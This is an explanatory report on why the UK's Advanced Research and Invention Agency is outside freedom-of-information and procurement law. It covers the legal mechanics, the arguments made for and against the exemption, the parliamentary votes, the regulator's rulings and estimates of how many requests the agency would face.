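# ARIA's exemption from freedom-of-information and procurement law: the objections, the government's replies and how to judge them

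## What ARIA is and which openness rules apply to it

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a UK public body that funds ambitious scientific research, expecting most of it to fall short of its goals. Parliament created it through the *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* (the ARIA Act), and it started work in January 2023. ARIA is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA), which requires public bodies to answer requests for information, and from procurement law, which governs how they buy goods and services. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, has to follow both. People have argued about ARIA's two exemptions since ministers introduced the bill in the House of Commons in March 2021.

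### The agency

In July 2020 the UK government announced plans to put £800 million into what became ARIA, an independent funder broadly modelled on the US Advanced Research Projects Agency, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022). The US agency, now the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), puts individual scientists in charge of large research programmes and gives them wide freedom over how to spend the money. ARIA copied this arrangement. Its programme directors, who are employees on fixed terms, each design a programme, select its projects and can cut one project to fund another.

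Under section 3 of the ARIA Act, ARIA "may give particular weight" to the potential benefits of research with a high risk of failure. Matt Clifford, the agency's chair, writes in ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) that the Act mandates a high appetite for risk, but strictly the word "may" only permits one. The section answers the complaint that a failed project is in itself a misuse of ARIA's powers, and it lets ARIA decide how much risk to take.

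At the end of March 2026, ARIA had 86 staff and 15 programmes. It spent £152.3 million in the 2025–26 financial year, about five times the £30.7 million it spent the year before. Of this, £128.5 million went on research and £10.4 million on staff. Parliament had authorised spending of up to £183.9 million. The research agreements in force at the end of the year, many of them running for several years, came to £514.1 million, or about £6 million per member of staff. ARIA therefore has few people to answer letters from the public, but manages a lot of public money. Universities received 38.3% of the year's new research awards by value, non-profit organisations 28.5%, companies 21.4% and public-sector organisations 11.5%.

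Some of ARIA's programmes concern the safety of artificial intelligence. Safeguarded AI funds work towards mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave in particular uses, and Scaling Trust funds work to let AI agents securely negotiate with and check on one another.

ARIA answers to Parliament through a sponsor department. This was originally the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS), then the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and since summer 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). The Secretary of State appoints the chair and other non-executive members, can attach conditions to ARIA's grant, and can require information from it. The Secretary of State can also give ARIA binding directions on national security grounds and, from February 2032, can dissolve it if both Houses approve.

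### How a freedom-of-information request works

FOIA grew out of a December 1997 White Paper, *Your Right to Know*, according to the Home Office's explanatory notes to the *Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2000). The right to request information came into force in January 2005.

Under the *Freedom of Information Act 2000*, anyone can ask a public authority in writing for information it holds. Requesters need not be British or give a reason. They can send the request by email, but it must include their name, an address for the reply and a description of the information. The authority must say whether it holds the information and, if it does, provide it. It must do both promptly, and within 20 working days after the request arrives. It must also give requesters reasonable advice and help, for instance in narrowing a request that is too broad.

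An authority can refuse some requests whatever the documents contain. It need not comply if it estimates that doing so would cost more than a limit ministers set in regulations; the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator for FOIA, directs readers to regulations made in 2004. Dividing a large request among friends may not avoid the limit, since ministers can let authorities add together the costs of requests from people who appear to be acting in concert or as part of a campaign. An authority can also refuse a vexatious request, and it can refuse to answer a substantially similar request from the same person until a reasonable interval has passed.

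Otherwise the outcome depends on the exemptions. In FOIA an exemption attaches to a kind of information, such as commercial secrets or advice to ministers, and the body that holds the information still has to deal with the request. A few exemptions are absolute, so a requester has no right to the information they cover. For the others, the authority must apply a public-interest test. It weighs the public interest in keeping the exemption against the public interest in disclosure, and must disclose the information unless the first is greater. The authority can take longer than twenty working days to apply the test, but it must tell the requester within those twenty days which exemption it is considering.

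When an authority refuses, it has to name the exemption, explain why it applies, and tell the requester how to complain. The requester can take the complaint to the ICO, which can order disclosure, and either side can then appeal to a tribunal.

FOIA's publication duty is less familiar than its duty to answer requests, but it matters as much for a funder. Every authority must adopt a publication scheme, approved by the Information Commissioner, that sets out the classes of information it publishes without being asked. In drawing up the scheme, the authority must have regard to the public interest in publishing the reasons for its decisions. A body outside FOIA is exempt from both duties.

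### What the exemptions would protect if ARIA were covered

If FOIA applied to ARIA, a journalist could use it to request the interim results of a project, the budget in a start-up's winning application, and a programme director's notes on why a rival application lost.

ARIA could probably withhold the interim results. Since October 2014, section 22A of FOIA has exempted information from a continuing research programme if somebody intends to publish a report of the research and earlier disclosure would be likely to prejudice the programme, its participants or the authority's own interests. The planned report does not have to include the information the journalist wants. An older exemption, in section 22, covers material that an authority already held for future publication when the request came in, even if it had not set a date, provided that it is reasonable to make the requester wait. The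 public-interest test applies to both exemptions.

The start-up's budget would fall under section 43, which protects trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests. The public-interest test applies here too. If the start-up gave ARIA the figures in confidence and could sue over their release, section 41 would also protect them, and that exemption is absolute.

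The programme director's notes would be hard to protect. Government departments have an exemption for the formulation of policy, but ARIA is not a department and could not use it. It would have to rely on section 36, on the effective conduct of public affairs, which covers disclosures that a "qualified person" reasonably believes would be likely to inhibit frank advice or the frank exchange of views in deliberation. For a body of ARIA's kind, the qualified person is a minister, or the body itself or one of its staff if a minister has authorised them. ARIA was designed to operate at a distance from ministers, yet it would need a minister's authority to protect its candid discussions, although a single general authorisation could cover all of them. Even then, the public-interest test would apply, so no programme director could promise an outside reviewer that a blunt opinion would stay private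 permanently.

FOIA therefore gives a research funder strong protection for unpublished science and confidential business information, but weaker protection for the reasoning behind a funding decision. The exemption for continuing research does little to protect that reasoning, because it covers information that comes out of the research, and notes on which applicant to fund are written before the research begins.

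### Absent from the list, with no clause to exclude it

ARIA is outside FOIA because nobody has added it to the bodies that FOIA covers. No clause of the ARIA Act exempts it, although writers often say the Act does.

Under section 3 of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a body is a public authority if it is listed in Schedule 1, if ministers have designated it by order, or if it is a publicly owned company. Schedule 1 has hundreds of entries, including UKRI and the National Audit Office, but ARIA is not listed in the version current to April 2026.

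ARIA also does not seem to count as a publicly owned company. FOIA treats any body corporate, including ARIA, as a company for this purpose, but the rule covers only companies whose members are all ministers, departments, authorities listed in Schedule 1, companies that such bodies wholly own, or people acting on their behalf. ARIA's members are its senior executives and non-executive directors, and under the ARIA Act the agency is neither a servant nor an agent of the Crown. ARIA can form companies, and any that it wholly owned would apparently be outside FOIA too, because a public body counts as an owner under this rule only if it is listed in Schedule 1.

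ARIA's omission from FOIA's list of public authorities was deliberate. An Act that creates a public body often adds it to that list at the same time. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, from the same year as the ARIA Act, did this for the Animal Sentience Committee. The drafters of the ARIA Act instead amended other statutes that use FOIA's definition of a public authority, on matters such as income tax, small business and data protection, so that each covers FOIA's public authorities *and* ARIA. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy explains that, for the purposes of those laws, ARIA is to be treated "in the same way as" a FOIA public authority. The drafters would not have needed these amendments if they had expected ARIA to be one. For procurement, they wrote explicitly that "contracting authority" does not include ARIA, and under the Procurement Act 2023 it is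 now an "excluded authority".

ARIA is missing from Schedule 1 to FOIA rather than expressly excluded from FOIA, so ministers could probably bring it under FOIA without a new Act of Parliament. Section 4 lets the Secretary of State or the Minister for the Cabinet Office add a body to Schedule 1 by order if legislation or government action created the body and ministers or the Crown appoint at least some of its members. ARIA appears to meet both conditions, since the ARIA Act established it and the Secretary of State appoints its chair. If the ARIA Act had expressly excluded ARIA from FOIA, a government that wanted to reverse this would probably have needed Parliament to repeal the exclusion.

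Orders of this kind are routine. The *Freedom of Information (Additional Public Authorities) Order 2010* added urban development corporations. A 2018 order added the British Film Institute and the Housing Ombudsman, and another, in force from September 2022, added Social Care Wales and the Biometrics and Forensics Ethics Group. Ministers did not use the 2022 order to add ARIA, though it took effect about six months after the ARIA Act became law.

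Ministers can also use an order to list a body for only some kinds of information, and Schedule 1 already has entries like this. FOIA covers the BBC except for information it holds for journalism, art or literature, and the Bank of England except for certain functions such as monetary policy. Ministers could likewise list ARIA for its grants, contracts and running costs, but not for its deliberations over which programmes to start. Anyone who defends the present position because programme directors need privacy has to explain why this narrower arrangement would not be enough.

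Reversing such an order would be harder than making it. Ministers can remove a body from this part of the list only if it has ceased to exist or no longer meets the conditions on how it was established and who appoints its members. Neither looks likely for ARIA in the near future. Ministers could limit the entry to particular kinds of information by a further order, but full removal would apparently take an Act. This is a reason for some caution about listing ARIA in full at the start, since a government could not easily try FOIA there for a few years and then reconsider.

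### The duties that remain and the duties that fall away

Being outside FOIA does not put ARIA outside every rule on openness. The table sets out the main duties and where each comes from.

| Duty | Does it bind ARIA? | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Release environmental information on request | Yes | Environmental Information Regulations 2004 (EIR), which reach bodies that carry out functions of public administration, whether or not they are in FOIA's Schedule 1 |
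| Give people the personal data it holds about them | Yes | Data protection law; ARIA Act, Schedule 3, paragraphs 13–15 and 18 |
| Report each year on the exercise of its functions | Yes | ARIA Act, Schedule 1, paragraph 15 |
| Prepare annual accounts and submit them to audit by the National Audit Office (NAO) | Yes | ARIA Act, Schedule 1, paragraph 14 |
| Keep its records as public records | Yes | Public Records Act 1958; ARIA Act, Schedule 3, paragraph 1 |
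| Submit to investigation by the Parliamentary Ombudsman | Yes | Parliamentary Commissioner Act 1967; ARIA Act, Schedule 3, paragraph 2 |
| Enter larger subsidies in a public database | Yes | Subsidy Control Act 2022, which applies to bodies that exercise public functions |
| Answer requests for other information within 20 working days | No | FOIA, sections 1 and 10; ARIA absent from Schedule 1 |
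| Give reasons for refusing such requests, and face complaints to the ICO about them | No | FOIA, sections 17 and 50; ARIA absent from Schedule 1 |
| Maintain an approved publication scheme | No | FOIA, section 19; ARIA absent from Schedule 1 |
| Follow public procurement rules when buying goods and services | No | Express exclusion, now in the Procurement Act 2023 |

The duties on environmental information and subsidies come from general law, and the ARIA Act neither imposes nor lifts them. Anyone relying on these duties therefore has to argue from the definitions in those other laws, which depend on the kind of work a body does. For environmental information, ARIA is left with duties close to those under FOIA but narrower in scope, and people can complain to the ICO.

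Although ARIA is exempt from freedom-of-information law, it counts as an "FOI public authority" for the purposes of data protection law alone. Among other things, this extends its duties to personal data in loose paper notes as well as in organised files. An unsuccessful applicant can therefore ask, within limits, what ARIA has written about them, but has no right to see what it wrote about the winner or about the merits of the two projects.

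ARIA's public-records status requires it to look after its records so that historians can eventually read them, but gives nobody a right to see current ones.

That leaves the annual report and accounts as the main regular source for most readers. The accounts are subject to firmer rules than the report. The Secretary of State can direct what they contain and how ARIA prepares them, and the Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the NAO, must examine, certify and report on them every year before they go to Parliament. The ARIA Act requires the annual report only to give an account of how the agency has exercised its functions. Under the Act, Parliament is entitled to a report each July or so, but not to a list of rejected applications, reviewers' scores, or a programme director's reasons for backing one team over another.

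## Assessing the reasons given for leaving ARIA out of freedom-of-information law

Ministers changed their public reason for leaving ARIA out of FOIA within about a month. On 17 February 2021 *The Times* reported a government briefing that the planned agency would be exempt, supposedly to stop applicants' rivals from gaining an unfair advantage. Two days later the Campaign for Freedom of Information, a pressure group, replied that FOIA already protected commercial secrets and research interests. Statewatch's *New research agency must not be exempt from freedom of information law* reproduces its statement in full. The Campaign was right, because FOIA's exemptions already cover most of what a rival would want.

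By 19 March the government's reason was administrative. In a policy statement that the ICO's *Decision notice* (2022) quotes at length, ministers described ARIA as "a small body with minimal administrative capacity" and said they would remove the burden of processing requests. ARIA would instead publish information about its activities on its own initiative. Ministers presented this as part of a wider effort to cut bureaucracy in research, because extra approval and review can stifle scientists' creativity.

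### The burden on a small agency

FOIA has no general exemption for small bodies. Maurice Frankel, the Campaign's director, listed parish councils, schools, dentists, opticians and internal drainage boards among those that already comply, according to the News Media Association's *Peers Voice Accountability Concerns Over ARIA FOI Exemption*. Frankel said that ARIA, with £800 million to spend, would be far better placed to answer requests than they were. The News Media Association, which represents newspaper publishers and so has an interest in the law, supported the Campaign and told peers it could see no justification for the exemption.

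One weakness of the comparison with parish councils is that few people outside a parish want its council's papers, whereas journalists were bound to take an interest in a large new research agency championed by Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's former chief adviser. Officials made roughly this argument. They expected more requests than was reasonable for a body of ARIA's size and thought this would be "inhibiting", according to openDemocracy's *Labour calls on government to come clean in secrecy row*.

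The forecast that requests would overwhelm ARIA needs figures to support it, and peers complained that ministers had none. Baroness Chapman of Darlington, speaking for Labour, said the government had produced "no evidence at all" for it, according to the News Media Association's *Peers Warn Excluding ARIA From FOI Will Damage Public Trust*. Critics cited figures of about 47 requests a year to DARPA and an average of fewer than 50 a year to each of Britain's research councils.

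Even a heavy load of requests would not obviously justify leaving ARIA out of the law altogether. Ministers chose to give it little administrative capacity, and could have paid for an information officer out of the £800 million. mySociety, the charity behind the request website WhatDoTheyKnow, argued in *Freedom of Information is good, and stops bad things happening* (2022) that having "a person sit in the corner" to process requests would hardly affect the agency's mission. This understates the work a little, because that person could log a request and write the reply, but may need the programme director to find the notes on a rejected project and explain what is sensitive in them.

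FOIA's cost limit would have kept down the work of answering requests without excluding ARIA, as would applying the Act to only some kinds of information ARIA holds. Ministers also set no size at which the exemption would end, so it still applies now that ARIA manages hundreds of millions of pounds, as it did before the agency had hired anyone.

### Freedom to take risks

Unlock Democracy, which campaigns for constitutional reform, and another group, the Citizens, wrote to ministers threatening legal action over the secrecy of ARIA's spending. According to openDemocracy, BEIS also defended the secrecy as a way to let talented people give all their attention to funding important research, an argument that did not depend on the number of requests.

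Lord Broers, an engineer who had spent many years at IBM, was also worried about recruitment. He told peers that talented people would not come to ARIA if they expected to be "entangled in a whole lot of bureaucratic government regulations", according to Hansard's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* (2021). He was talking about intellectual property, but he later voted against bringing ARIA under FOIA.

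In *Freedom of information rules are a poor tool for scrutinising research funding*, John Womersley made a fuller case for the exemption, although he opposed it. Womersley is a physicist who used to run the Science and Technology Facilities Council, one of Britain's research councils. He wrote that civil servants tend to be punished more for failure than they are rewarded for success, and that fear of bad headlines can paralyse them. He said ARIA's managers would be closely involved in their projects and would have to take responsibility for many failures, and he doubted that the British press could resist "clickbait misunderstandings" of those failures.

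Womersley also doubted that requests would catch much bad spending, which he thought internal controls, the board, auditors and Parliament should prevent. He said FOI reveals things that have passed those controls but embarrass managers, such as severance packages and legal settlements, usually because an insider has tipped somebody off. Without a tip, he thought, requests are merely speculative. His favourite example was a request for the amount that staff at one research council had charged to expenses at the local Burger King.

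He still concluded that, on balance, he would not have excluded ARIA: "A blanket exemption just looks bad." He wrote that the government's record on commercial and procurement decisions did not inspire confidence and that ARIA already had enough doubters.

Womersley's account of what most requests are like deserves some weight, since he ran a body that had to answer them. But severance packages and legal settlements are also paid with public money, and an auditor may have no reason to draw attention to one that managers properly authorised. A law can also be worth having for its rare successes. mySociety concedes that most requests do not uncover big scandals, but says that one led to the Owen Paterson affair, in which an MP broke the rules on lobbying for companies that paid him.

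Womersley supports the fear of headlines from experience but gives no data. His remedy also moves partway towards the critics' position, since he wanted ARIA to be open about its first projects, how it selected them and how much risk they involved. FOIA's exemptions give the least protection to the reasoning behind funding decisions, so he was asking ARIA to volunteer some of what the law might otherwise have made it disclose.

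Lord Callanan, the BEIS minister who defended the policy in the Lords, was blunter about FOIA. According to mySociety, he called it a "truly malign piece of legislation" that achieved nothing, and said releases seldom caused the government any problems. mySociety concluded that ministers' real objection was to FOI in general, and that Callanan would not have bothered to block a law as useless as he claimed.

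This last inference fails because a law can be useless and still expensive to comply with. But Callanan's remarks do weaken the government's case. If releases seldom cause problems, managers have little reason to be timid about them. And if FOIA is bad law everywhere, ministers should repeal or reform it for everyone rather than exempt ARIA alone.

### Publication and audit as substitutes

Ministers offered publication by ARIA itself as a substitute for freedom-of-information requests. The policy statement gave the purpose as encouraging "coalescence around its programmatic goals", which seems to mean drawing researchers towards ARIA's aims. That is a good reason for a funder to publish, but it has little to do with scrutiny. A funder that publishes to recruit researchers will describe its programmes in detail, but has no particular reason to explain why it rejected a good team.

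BEIS also pointed to other checks. The NAO would audit ARIA, and select committees would question it. ARIA would submit an annual report and accounts, and would have powers to set up conflict-of-interest procedures. A BEIS spokesperson told openDemocracy that these provisions were "rigorous and proportionate".

Under each of these checks, someone other than the public chooses what to examine. An auditor or a committee of MPs may never look at a grant that a local reporter or a losing applicant wants to know about. mySociety called FOIA "swiss-army-knife legislation" because it saves the government from devising a separate disclosure system for every new agency. The government had to devise such a system for ARIA, and it left most of the details to the agency.

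ARIA has published more than the ARIA Act requires. In July 2025 Lord Vallance of Balham, then the science minister, told peers that it published information on all recipients of programme funding, transactions relating to its running costs, and the regional spread of its money (Hansard, 2025). Lord Patel, a crossbench peer, praised its openness. Vallance agreed that ARIA put more information in the public domain than "almost any other body in the world", but gave no comparison to support this.

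An episode from earlier that year counts against Vallance's statement that ARIA published the names of funding recipients as a matter of course. Democracy for Sale, an investigative newsletter, had used the Environmental Information Regulations (EIR) to ask who had received money under a theme called Scoping Our Planet. ARIA refused, on the grounds that the information was not environmental. It disclosed much of the information, covering about £5 million of funding, only after a complaint to the ICO, which then ruled that ARIA had breached the regulations. The newsletter got the names because it had a legal right to ask for them.

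### Public trust

Several peers argued that the exemption would harm ARIA itself. Viscount Stansgate, a Labour peer, said that an agency with "the right to fail" needed public support, and would lose it if people struggled to find out what ARIA was doing. Lord Fox, a Liberal Democrat, thought the exemption was a good way to "engender mistrust". Baroness Chapman predicted that ARIA's activities would become known anyway, but in a less controlled way and with more suspicion.

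Nobody in these debates seems to have had survey evidence, so the argument rests on a plausible guess about how people react to secrecy. The early coverage supports it to some extent. Before ARIA existed, Tom Brake, the head of Unlock Democracy, said in openDemocracy's *Defence research agency must be subject to Freedom of Information* that ministers wanted to avoid embarrassment over the next "high risk, no reward" project. The headline wrongly called ARIA a defence agency. The exemption had given journalists a story about secrecy when there was very little else to report about the agency.

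Stansgate added that ministers could use their national security powers if some of ARIA's work turned out to be sensitive. But FOIA's own national security exemption would be a simpler way to handle requests for information about that work.

The ICO was worried about both trust and precedent. It told peers that without FOIA there would be "a lack of transparency, accountability, trust and confidence in ARIA". In November 2021, a few days before leaving office as Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham told MPs that ministers set a disrespectful "tone from the top" about freedom of information when they argue for exempting new public bodies (Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2021). Officials elsewhere in government might then take their own duties less seriously. This objection would hold even if ARIA never misused any money, although it is hard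 to measure how much one small agency affects habits across Whitehall.

### What the comparison with DARPA shows

Ministers cited DARPA's success as a reason to give ARIA unusual freedom. Critics replied that DARPA has that freedom even though it answers requests under US freedom-of-information law. These critics included the Campaign for Freedom of Information, Liberal Democrat peers and Ed Miliband, then Labour's shadow business secretary.

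The comparison with DARPA is good evidence that an agency can be subject to freedom-of-information requests and still do work that ministers admire. It does not show that requests do no harm, since nobody knows what DARPA would have achieved without them.

US agencies can withhold internal deliberations that precede a decision if they can foresee harm from release, and they don't have to apply a public-interest test. ARIA would have to rely on section 36 of the UK's FOIA, which does require one. A DARPA manager's blunt notes on a rejected proposal are therefore better protected than an ARIA programme director's would be. This difference could justify stronger protection for ARIA's deliberations, but it is a poor reason to exempt its contracts and running costs.

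One answer to the comparison with DARPA was that it charges fees for freedom-of-information requests, which would keep their number down. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, told peers that the news media, educational staff and people making requests in the public interest paid nothing, and that in practice only commercial requesters paid.

In July 2025 Vallance gave a different answer. He said that DARPA was much larger than ARIA, and that the US agencies built on the same model probably had close to 1,000 staff between them. A larger agency can handle more requests, but on the critics' figures DARPA was receiving fewer than one a week, which hardly requires hundreds of staff.

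Vallance also told peers that the people who created the original US agency in the 1950s and 1960s said other countries had failed to copy it because they kept everything "on too short a leash". But the agency dates from 1958 and the US freedom-of-information law took effect only in 1967, so its creators were probably thinking of approvals and budget controls. The ARIA Act already frees ARIA from much of that.

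### Votes in the Commons and the Lords

Labour tried to remove the exemption in the Commons on 7 June 2021 and lost by 364 votes to 263, as The New European reported. The Lords vote on 14 December 2021 was much closer. Lord Clement-Jones's amendment to make ARIA a public authority under FOIA failed by 126 votes to 134, according to the division list in UK Parliament's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* (2021). The ICO's notice mentions this defeat next to the bill's third reading on 10 January 2022, so the two dates are easy to confuse.

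| Group | For the amendment | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | 64 | 0 |
| Liberal Democrat | 48 | 0 |
| Conservative | 0 | 115 |
| Crossbench | 8 | 11 |
| Other | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 126 | 134 |

The vote followed party lines almost completely. Crossbench peers, who belong to no party, split eight to eleven. Lord Morse, who ran the NAO until 2019, was among the eight, so at least one person with long experience of auditing public bodies thought audit was not enough.

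The amendment would have passed if five of its opponents had voted for it. The Commons could then have overturned it, and probably would have, judging by the majority of 101 there. The amendment would have listed ARIA in full, with no carve-out for its deliberations, so the result shows little about how peers would have voted on a narrower version.

### The request for the government's evidence

On 24 May 2021, while Parliament was debating the bill, openDemocracy asked for copies of the government's evidence for exempting ARIA. In reply to an earlier request, BEIS had told openDemocracy that private discussion had let the government reach a "considered and evidence-informed position" on the exemption.

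BEIS refused on 21 June, and again on 9 September after an internal review. It relied on section 35 of FOIA, which exempts information about the formulation or development of government policy. A department can use this exemption without showing that disclosure would do harm, but it must still apply the public-interest test, and the outcome of the dispute depended on that test.

BEIS argued that ministers and officials needed a safe space to debate the exemption, because the bill was still before Parliament and amendments on the exemption were coming in both Houses. It said they would be less frank if they expected their discussions to become public. BEIS also argued that parliamentary debate would largely meet the public interest in scrutiny. This was a strange argument, because MPs and peers had to debate the exemption without seeing the evidence.

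openDemocracy complained to the ICO on 8 December 2021, six days before the Lords vote. The ICO ruled on 29 April 2022, in decision IC-144871-H3T3. By then the ARIA Act had been law for two months.

The Commissioner accepted much of BEIS's case: the papers concerned the formulation of policy, the matter was still live when the request arrived, and disclosure might have intruded on the safe space to some extent. But ministers had announced the exemption in March 2021, so there was less left to protect. The factors he counted in favour of disclosure were the large sums of public money, the unusual decision to treat one public body differently from others, and the restriction on scrutiny that this decision would itself bring. He also thought disclosure would have helped the parliamentary debates on which BEIS was relying.

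The Commissioner also considered the claim that disclosure has a chilling effect, meaning that people speak less frankly if their words may become public. He did not think this was a significant risk in this case. Some of the information was already public, and he considered ministers and their advisers robust enough to cope with disclosure.

The Commissioner also noted that the government had often cited DARPA's success and freedom of operation as reasons for creating ARIA, yet DARPA had always been subject to freedom-of-information law. He saw an "apparent contradiction" in following the American model except on this point. He ordered BEIS to disclose the papers within 35 days, but allowed it to remove one person's name.

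The ruling decided only whether BEIS had to release certain papers, though campaigners treated it as a verdict on the exemption. The ICO was also not neutral on the exemption, since it had already urged Parliament to bring ARIA under FOIA.

BEIS won two other cases about the same policy. On the same day as this ruling, the ICO let it withhold the information openDemocracy had sought in an earlier request (ICO, *Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy*, 2022). In November 2022 the ICO let it withhold emails and instant messages that ministers and their private offices had sent or received about the exclusion (ICO, *Department for Business, Energy & Industrial Strategy*, 2022, a second notice with the same title). These rulings suggest that FOIA gives policy discussions a fair amount of protection, even when the policy is controversial and the regulator dislikes it.

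### What the released papers amount to

BEIS held relevant information in three documents, so campaigners' prediction that there would be nothing to release was wrong if taken literally. Brake had said the most likely reason for BEIS's reluctance was that no logic existed, and Katherine Gundersen of the Campaign for Freedom of Information had said "you can bet there's no evidence".

The ICO's notice leaves the passages themselves to a confidential annex but outlines the material. The documents also dealt with other matters and contained limited information about the exemption. Some of that information was already public by the time of the request. All of it dated from before Kwasi Kwarteng became business secretary in January 2021, so the government was assembling its case before it announced the agency.

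BEIS and the Commissioner also disagreed about what counted as evidence. BEIS wanted to leave out some passages because they were only "commentary surrounding the decision", or concerned how the government would implement it and how interested parties would receive it. The Commissioner decided that these passages were evidence for the same reasons as the material BEIS accepted as evidence. If the two were that similar, the accepted evidence may also have been largely commentary.

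The outline is more consistent with a few passages of internal advice than with a study of how many requests ARIA would receive. A short passage could contain a sound estimate, but ministers had strong reason to quote one when peers were accusing them of having no evidence, and they apparently did not.

After the release, openDemocracy's *Revealed* (2022) reported that experts said the papers "confirm how weak the government's case is". openDemocracy had spent a year fighting for the papers and was hardly neutral. Readers can ask ARIA's sponsor department for copies and judge for themselves, since FOIA covers government departments and BEIS has already had to disclose this material once.

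### The committee's criticism in 2022

The ICO's ruling came out on the same day as the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Ninth Report* (2022). The report was mainly about the Clearing House, a Cabinet Office team that advised departments on difficult requests, but the committee also asked the government to reconsider ARIA's exemption. It saw the exemption as part of a worrying drift in government towards treating transparency as a hindrance. The committee's chair, William Wragg, was a Conservative, so by this point the criticism no longer came only from opposition parties and campaigners.

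The government refused in July 2022. Tevye Markson (2022), in *'Disappointing': Cabinet Office rejects call for more transparency about secretive FoI unit*, reported its reply that both Houses had "debated extensively and agreed to" the exemption and that it had "no plans to revisit this decision". The debates had been long, but the reply addressed only procedure, not the committee's worry about the general drift. Both Houses had also voted before BEIS released its evidence.

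### Labour's change of position

Labour opposed the exemption in both Houses in 2021. Miliband said there was "no justification" for it and told ministers to publish their evidence immediately. In the Lords, Baroness Chapman called the issue "a matter of principle" and asked whether the government believed in transparency. Labour's front bench there signed and voted for the Clement-Jones amendment.

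On 8 July 2025, a year after Labour came to power, Lord Clement-Jones quoted Chapman's question to the new government and asked whether it would bring ARIA under FOIA. Vallance replied that the government had "no plans" to do so, almost the same words the Conservative government had used in 2022. Clement-Jones said Vallance's arguments sounded dangerously like Lord Callanan's.

Two of the Labour peers who had voted for the amendment now sounded doubtful about FOIA itself. Lord Reid of Cardowan asked the minister to consider Tony Blair's view that introducing it was the worst mistake he ever made. Lord Watts worried that somebody could use AI to generate 100,000 questions in half an hour. Vallance had not looked into this but agreed it was possible. But this problem affects every public body, and FOIA's rules on vexatious and coordinated requests already deal with part of it.

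A party may reasonably change its mind when it learns something new, and by 2025 ARIA had been running for two and a half years. Vallance could point to the information it published and the 300 hours it had spent on EIR requests over the previous few months. He also argued that ARIA was small and agile, that it had limited administrative capacity, and that its staff should spend their time on research, but those arguments would have been familiar in 2021.

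Vallance had also sat on ARIA's board before becoming a minister, as he mentioned when peers asked about the search for a new chief executive. He therefore knew the agency's workload first-hand, but he was defending arrangements under which he had helped to run it.

In opposition, Labour called for FOIA to cover ARIA. In government, it can probably make this change without a new Act, through an order adding ARIA to FOIA's list. ARIA is currently exempt from all of FOIA's requirements, although Vallance told peers that it "is freed from some of the requirements of that Act". His description would be accurate if an order listed ARIA only for its grants, contracts and running costs.

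## Estimating the workload that requests would bring

Neither the Conservative ministers of 2021 nor Vallance in 2025 told Parliament how many requests they expected ARIA to receive. Request counts from similar bodies and ARIA's own experience of the EIR allow a rough estimate.

### Requests to similar bodies

Lord Browne of Ladyton, a Labour peer, read out the critics' figures, which came from the Campaign for Freedom of Information, in November 2021, according to Hansard's *Grand Committee* (2021). From 2009 to 2019 the US defence department received an average of 47 requests a year about DARPA. In 2017–18, just before the UK's research councils became part of UKRI, six of them received an average of 48 each. The Home Office and the Ministry of Justice each received nearly 5,000 in 2019, and Browne suspected that ministers were using departments like these to estimate how many requests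 ARIA would receive.

DARPA's fees probably don't explain its low number of requests, since the research councils received about as many even though FOIA requests to them are normally free. When Lord Clement-Jones asked why ARIA would be inundated, Lord Callanan said it was "a fairly new and exciting agency doing new things". That is a fair reason to expect more than 48 requests a year, though it doesn't indicate how many more. The councils' figure is also an average, so one of them may have received many more requests in a particular year.

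The figures for DARPA are old, and newer ones are hard to find. The US defence department, since renamed the Department of War, received 77,423 requests in the year to September 2025, according to its *Freedom of Information Act Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. That was 25% more than the 61,858 in the Department of Defense's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2024*. Neither total shows how many requests were about DARPA, which the 2025 report does not list among the parts of the department that handle their own requests. Even if requests about DARPA had doubled since 2019, it would still be getting fewer than two a week.

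ARPA-E, DARPA's counterpart for energy research, was another model for ARIA and is also subject to US freedom-of-information law. The US Department of Energy's *In the Matter of Informed Consent Action Network* (2025) decided an appeal against ARPA-E's reply to a request. That request had an "HQ" reference number, so the department probably counts ARPA-E's requests together with those to its headquarters. The whole department received 4,000 requests in the 2024 fiscal year, according to Federal News Network's *Veterans Affairs sets new record for disability and pension claims processing* (2025).

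For small British bodies the evidence is thinner. Maurice Frankel gave no request figures for the parish councils and drainage boards he listed.

If ARIA received requests at the research councils' rate, it would get more than one a year for every two of its 86 staff. Ministers could reasonably call that disproportionate to its size, but whether ARIA could cope depends more on how long each request takes to handle.

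### The 300 hours

Ministers have offered only one measurement of the workload. Vallance told peers on 8 July 2025 that EIR requests had taken 300 hours "over the past few months" (Hansard, 2025), which is eight weeks' work for one person on a 37.5-hour week.

The regulations behind FOIA's cost limit value staff time at £25 an hour, which would make these 300 hours worth £7,500. The limit is £600 for central government departments and £450 for other public bodies, as a witness told MPs in the House of Commons Procedure Committee's *Written Parliamentary Questions* (2026). ARIA is not a department, so it would come under the lower limit, which equals 18 hours of staff time.

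ARIA's *Reporting and policies* lists dated responses to 20 EIR requests, seven of which ARIA had answered by the day Vallance spoke. One of the seven dated from August 2024, and the other six had arrived between 25 April and 6 June 2025. The average was 50 hours per request if all 300 hours went on those six, or about 43 if they covered all seven. Both averages are more than twice the 18-hour limit.

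These averages may be too high, because the list may be incomplete. Vallance said ARIA published its responses to all EIR requests, but ARIA says the list covers responses with material "likely to be of wider public interest". Any requests that ARIA answered but did not list would lower the averages.

Some of the listed requests were large. One from April 2025 asked for correspondence, internal briefings, funding decisions, risk reviews and records of meetings on geoengineering. The requester later narrowed it to the 21 successful applicants and their research proposals. Another, from May, asked how ARIA had recruited an oversight committee. After four weeks the requester narrowed it to internal emails, and ARIA took another four weeks to reply.

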